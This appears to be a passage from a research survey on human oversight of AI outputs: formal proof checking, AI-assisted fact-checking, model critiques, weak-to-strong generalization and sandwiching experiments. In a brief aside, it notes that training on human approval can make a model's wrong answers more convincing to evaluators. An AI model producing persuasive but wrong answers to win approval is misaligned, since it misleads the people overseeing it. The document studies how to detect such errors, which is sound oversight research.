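AI systems now produce research mathematics in this form. *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) proves a conjecture in algebra, and AI agents wrote the first complete argument as an ordinary proof. Agents then translated it into Lean, changing the parts that Lean couldn't check as written. A program called Comparator confirmed that the proved theorems matched statements in separate files, which use only definitions from Lean's shared mathematical library. Two independent checkers accepted the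 proofs. The human authors reviewed how the printed text corresponds to the Lean version, but the correctness of the formal steps didn't depend on their judgement.

In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on finite fields, another author specified what he had checked himself. He checked that the formal statements and definitions captured his main results. He also checked two published results that the Lean code takes as axioms, since Lean accepts an axiom without proof. He did not review the rest of the code, which AI models had written, but he checked the printed proof by hand.

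A formal check covers only what someone has formalised. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses Lean to verify two theorems, but it also relies on a search program that the author tested against independent data and did not formally verify.

These checks give more reliable training labels when a step passes than when it fails. If a step compiles and its formal version is faithful, the label "correct" is about as reliable as a label can be. If it doesn't compile, the step may be false, the translation may be poor, or the step may omit details that any specialist could supply. Any of these could explain the changes to the Stafford proof. Labelling every failure "wrong" would teach a verifier to reject terse but valid arguments, much as several model graders in QEDBench marked proofs down for omitting standard steps.

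Simple logical systems avoid this problem, because a program can decide whether each step follows and give a counterexample if it doesn't. A developer could have a generator reason in such a system, collect any number of exact step labels and train a verifier on them. But the verifier would have to judge ordinary prose, where a typical fault is a claim justified only by "similarly" rather than an invalid formal inference. Like the detectors trained on injected errors, it might do much worse there, so the developer would need to test it on natural errors labelled by people.

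## Experiments with people checking model outputs

Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, human labels are useful only where they are right and the model is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for such cases in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate than the annotators overall, but the annotators improved the results by judging the sentences on which it had low confidence.

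### Sending people the uncertain sentences

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The experiment's annotators came from Prolific, an online service that recruits study participants. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

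The AI fact-checker, a fine-tuned Gemini model, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy on all sentences (%) |
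|---|---|
| Single annotators | 75.1 |
| Majority vote of annotators | 80.6 |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7 |
| AI, with annotators deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3 |
| The same, with annotators who saw evidence | 91.3 |

The AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower on 280 sentences. It was correct on 60.5 percent of these, while the annotators' majority vote was correct on 71.3 percent. The 280 sentences make up 14.6 percent of the set, so the annotators' 10.8-point advantage on them adds about 1.6 points overall.

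Even perfect annotators could have raised the total only to about 93.5 percent. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so nobody checked them. Many of these are probably like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which repeated sampling can't detect. Also sending annotators a random sample of the confident cases, as the OPV project did with mathematics solutions, would at least show how common such mistakes are.

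Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. The exact cut-off doesn't seem critical, since a range of cut-offs below 74 percent also gave better results than the AI alone.

### Why the majority vote gained so little

If five annotators are each right 75 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability

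0.75^5 + 5 · 0.75^4 · 0.25 + 10 · 0.75^3 · 0.25^2 ≈ 0.90

Each sentence had 5.5 verdicts on average, but the majority vote reached only 80.6 percent accuracy. An appendix gives 84.7 percent for what seems to be the same vote, still well below 90. The most likely explanation is that annotators tend to make mistakes on the same sentences.

For example, suppose annotators are right 90 percent of the time on four fifths of the sentences and 15 percent of the time on the rest. A single annotator is then right 75 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of five annotators is right about 80 percent of the time, and a vote of a hundred is hardly more accurate.

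Other things may have lowered the result. Some sentences had fewer than five verdicts, and the team counted ties as "inaccurate". Some gold labels may also have been wrong, in which case every careful annotator would be scored as wrong. But if shared mistakes are the main cause, the money for a sixth or seventh reading would be better spent on better information for annotators.

### Evidence without a verdict

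The AI's verdict was wrong on four in ten of the 280 uncertain sentences, so its help could easily mislead people. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 72 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdicts, significantly improved accuracy.

| What annotators saw | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) | All 280 sentences (%) |
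|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

These figures are for single annotators, and the 45 percent is calculated from the other two numbers in its row. Annotators who saw the AI's verdicts often followed them. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they relied on it too much and did much worse than people with no help. Annotators given a verdict with an argument can finish the task without checking anything, while those given a quotation still have to compare it with the sentence.

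Annotators over-relied even though the screen warned them that the information could be misleading, and offering to double their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their verdicts were right didn't prevent it. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9 percent. This is weak evidence against debate, because the model wasn't trained to argue both sides and the display had twice as much text as any other.

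### What practice changed

The 91.3 percent result came from a later round that was open to all previous participants. With evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3 percent for the unassisted vote in the first round. That comparison combines the effects of evidence and practice.

A third round helps to separate the effects of practice and evidence. By then, single annotators without help were right on 82.7 percent of the full set, up from 75.1 percent. When these more practised annotators decided the 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with evidence. Practice could account for about half of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. It could account for more, since the third round had fewer verdicts per sentence and so gained less from voting.

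By the third round, the AI's full output, including its confidence, had become harmful, lowering single annotators' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. One plausible reason is that beginners benefit from evidence they would have missed, while experienced annotators can find most of it themselves but may still follow a wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who measures an assistant's benefit once, with new annotators, shouldn't expect it to last.

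### Pointing people to a fault

For reasoning or code, the most useful evidence may be a specific suspected fault. DeepSeekMath-V2's reviewers could check a suspected fault more easily than they could find one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea at OpenAI with summaries. One passage described a hard-working "king Steve" who turned out to be a character in Minecraft. The model's summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

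Annotators listed as many faults as they could, either unaided or after seeing eight critiques from a model. They found about 50 percent more faults with the critiques. They found at least one fault in 78 percent of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54 percent when unaided.

Annotators with help might simply have accepted more false criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Annotators found that flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with help. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms valid in both cases, 73 and 71 percent respectively. This is good evidence that the critiques revealed real faults, although annotators with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also easy enough for people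 to do unaided in about ten minutes.

The model was better at recognising bad summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them. When it chose between two summaries, its own score for whether each had a flaw was a better guide than its written critiques, even though people checked them. There was no sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. The models may have had knowledge they didn't put into words, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* poses an extreme form of this problem. But the score may also have used superficial clues, such as a writing style typical of careless authors. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the score.

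McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the same idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, describe each bug and rate critiques of the altered programs. They used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique included a warning that a directory with a similar name would also pass this check.

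CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63 percent of cases. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were about as complete as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques people wrote without help. The editors contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms.

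McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have led some people to lower a rating unfairly.

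A more serious limitation is that the test on natural errors used only bugs an annotator had already noticed, so it left out errors that people overlook. Inserted bugs can be harder to spot, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these bugs are quite different from the errors models make. They also warn that a critic could remove some human biases from labels and introduce consistent new ones.

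### Do a model's explanations help readers judge it?

In most everyday use, readers have only the model's own explanation to help them check an answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students judged 83.6 percent correctly from the answer alone and 80.9 percent with the explanation. This is a difference of about four judgements out of 152 of each kind, which is weak evidence that the explanations did harm. But it suggests that they weren't much help to students who could solve the problems themselves.

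Language models in the same test improved from 55 to 85 percent accuracy when they saw the justification. The 55 percent figure is artificially low because Zhu and colleagues chose the problems so that a model's quick verdict would be wrong on about half of them. The models also reached 85 percent without the justification when they could reason before judging the answer.

To compare generators, Zhu and colleagues defined a score called balanced verifiability:

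v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Each term is the share of correct verdicts that raters give after reading the justification, for one group of answers.

- v_FP covers wrong answers that raters had accepted without the justification.
- v_TN covers wrong answers they had rejected.
- v_FN covers right answers they had rejected.
- v_TP covers right answers they had accepted.

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on the first two groups and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Raters therefore get no credit for trusting a model that is usually right.

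Across seven generators and five sets of questions, the more accurate generators tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to identify. The raters were all language models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' in the small human study (a kappa of about 0.5), so the pattern may be weaker or stronger in people. Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

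Rewriting the justifications in a clearer or simpler style gave inconsistent results and lowered the score on school word problems. Adding uncertain wording to the answers the model was least confident in hardly helped. Two methods that added information helped more. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and marked where they differed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, but they fit Jain's finding that people need something to check an answer against, which a more fluent explanation alone doesn't provide.

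### When the experts do worse than the model

The Prolific annotators and the students weren't specialists, so experts might do better. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets for testing this in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. In most of the datasets, experts marked or described the errors in long answers, so researchers can check whether a person or model rejects an answer for the right reason.

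The medical questions show how hard such labels are to get. The extended 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* describes 319 exam questions, four fifths of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians, who could search the web, assessed each of its answers. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, which comes to roughly 300 hours in total. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The team couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, so it left these questions out of the main tests.

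On the other 222 questions, a single clinician approved 92 percent of the right answers but caught only 44 percent of the flawed ones. Clinicians described the same error as the gold label in 34 percent of flawed answers, while the best model did so in 80 percent. This gap is probably wider with newer models.

The clinicians may have relied too much on GPT-4's answers. One of them assessed every question and agreed with GPT-4 on 69 percent of the first 149. The team then told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only a fifth of the questions correctly. On the remaining questions, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58 percent, and agreement with the official key rose from 46 to 58 percent. The warning made no clear difference to the other clinicians. Nobody answered the questions without seeing GPT-4's reasoning, so the study can't show how much of the clinicians' error came from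 being persuaded by it and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

The comparison may be unfair to doctors. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, while the questions assumed American practice. A panel might also have done better than one person, and newer models may have seen the questions in training, because the source dataset has been public since 2021.

Experts did much better in Lojban, where they identified 87 percent of the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched them, but the other models were well behind. Experts and models both struggled when an argument about a computer program reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40 percent of these arguments and the experts in 26 percent. Some of these failures may reflect differences in wording, because experts often described the flaws differently and a language model decided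 whether two descriptions matched. Still, measuring how many errors an annotator finds is much better than relying on the annotator's qualifications.

### Training on a weaker labeller's verdicts

A verifier trained on imperfect labels may still turn out better than the people who supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this possibility with a small model in the role of the annotator. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the larger model recovers:

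recovered share = (larger model trained on weak labels − small model) / (larger model trained on correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60 percent and the larger one scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels. If the larger model scores 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it copies every label, including the mistakes, it scores 60 percent and has recovered none of the gap.

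On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and the performance of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. A pretrained model may already know how to do the task, so even poor labels are enough to show it what the task is. This is the best reason to expect a verifier to become more accurate than its annotators.

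The unrecovered half shows that the weak labels still held GPT-4 back. Some of this loss probably came from GPT-4 copying the labeller's mistakes, which the training rewards. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that too much training on weak labels makes the stronger model overfit to them, and that inaccurate or badly calibrated verdicts from the labeller limit what the stronger model can learn. Stopping training early may help, but choosing the best moment to stop is difficult without some correct labels.

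Recovery was particularly poor at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. This is the task closest to training a verifier on human judgements, so the encouraging results on other language tasks may not hold for verifiers. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make it easier for them to copy human mistakes than it was for GPT-4 to copy a small model's. They add that GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

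### Testing people where nobody knows the answer

Each of these experiments needed known answers, which is the strongest objection to applying their results to models that know more than all of us. Without those answers, Jain and colleagues couldn't have shown that people beat the AI on uncertain sentences, and Burns and colleagues couldn't have measured how much of the gap GPT-4 recovered.

Gold labels may also be wrong in ways that favour people. In Jain and colleagues' study, the ordinary annotators got about 30 more of the 280 uncertain sentences right than the AI did. If 15 of the gold labels repeated a mistake that the annotators had made and the AI had avoided, correcting them would erase this advantage, because each correction would take one right answer from the annotators and give one to the AI. Fifteen labels is about 5 percent of the 280, a smaller share than Seo and colleagues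 found to be wrong in existing fact-checking benchmarks. The mistakes probably wouldn't all favour the annotators, and Jain and colleagues found the gold labels very accurate when they reviewed some of them. But trained fact-checkers are most likely to share other people's mistakes on hard sentences.

The objection can be partly answered by testing judges who know less than the model and having experts supply the gold labels. This setup is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. Recchia and colleagues designed their datasets for it. A method that fails in this setup is unlikely to work on harder problems, but one that succeeds has been shown to work only on errors that some expert could recognise. When experts also know less than the model, they may be unable to tell a real fault from an invented one, and there may be no source to quote.

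Researchers could test people on questions that nobody can answer yet, but only in fields where a reliable answer eventually comes. For example, they could ask mathematicians to judge a model's proof of an open problem, with and without help, and score their verdicts once a proof assistant has checked a formal version.
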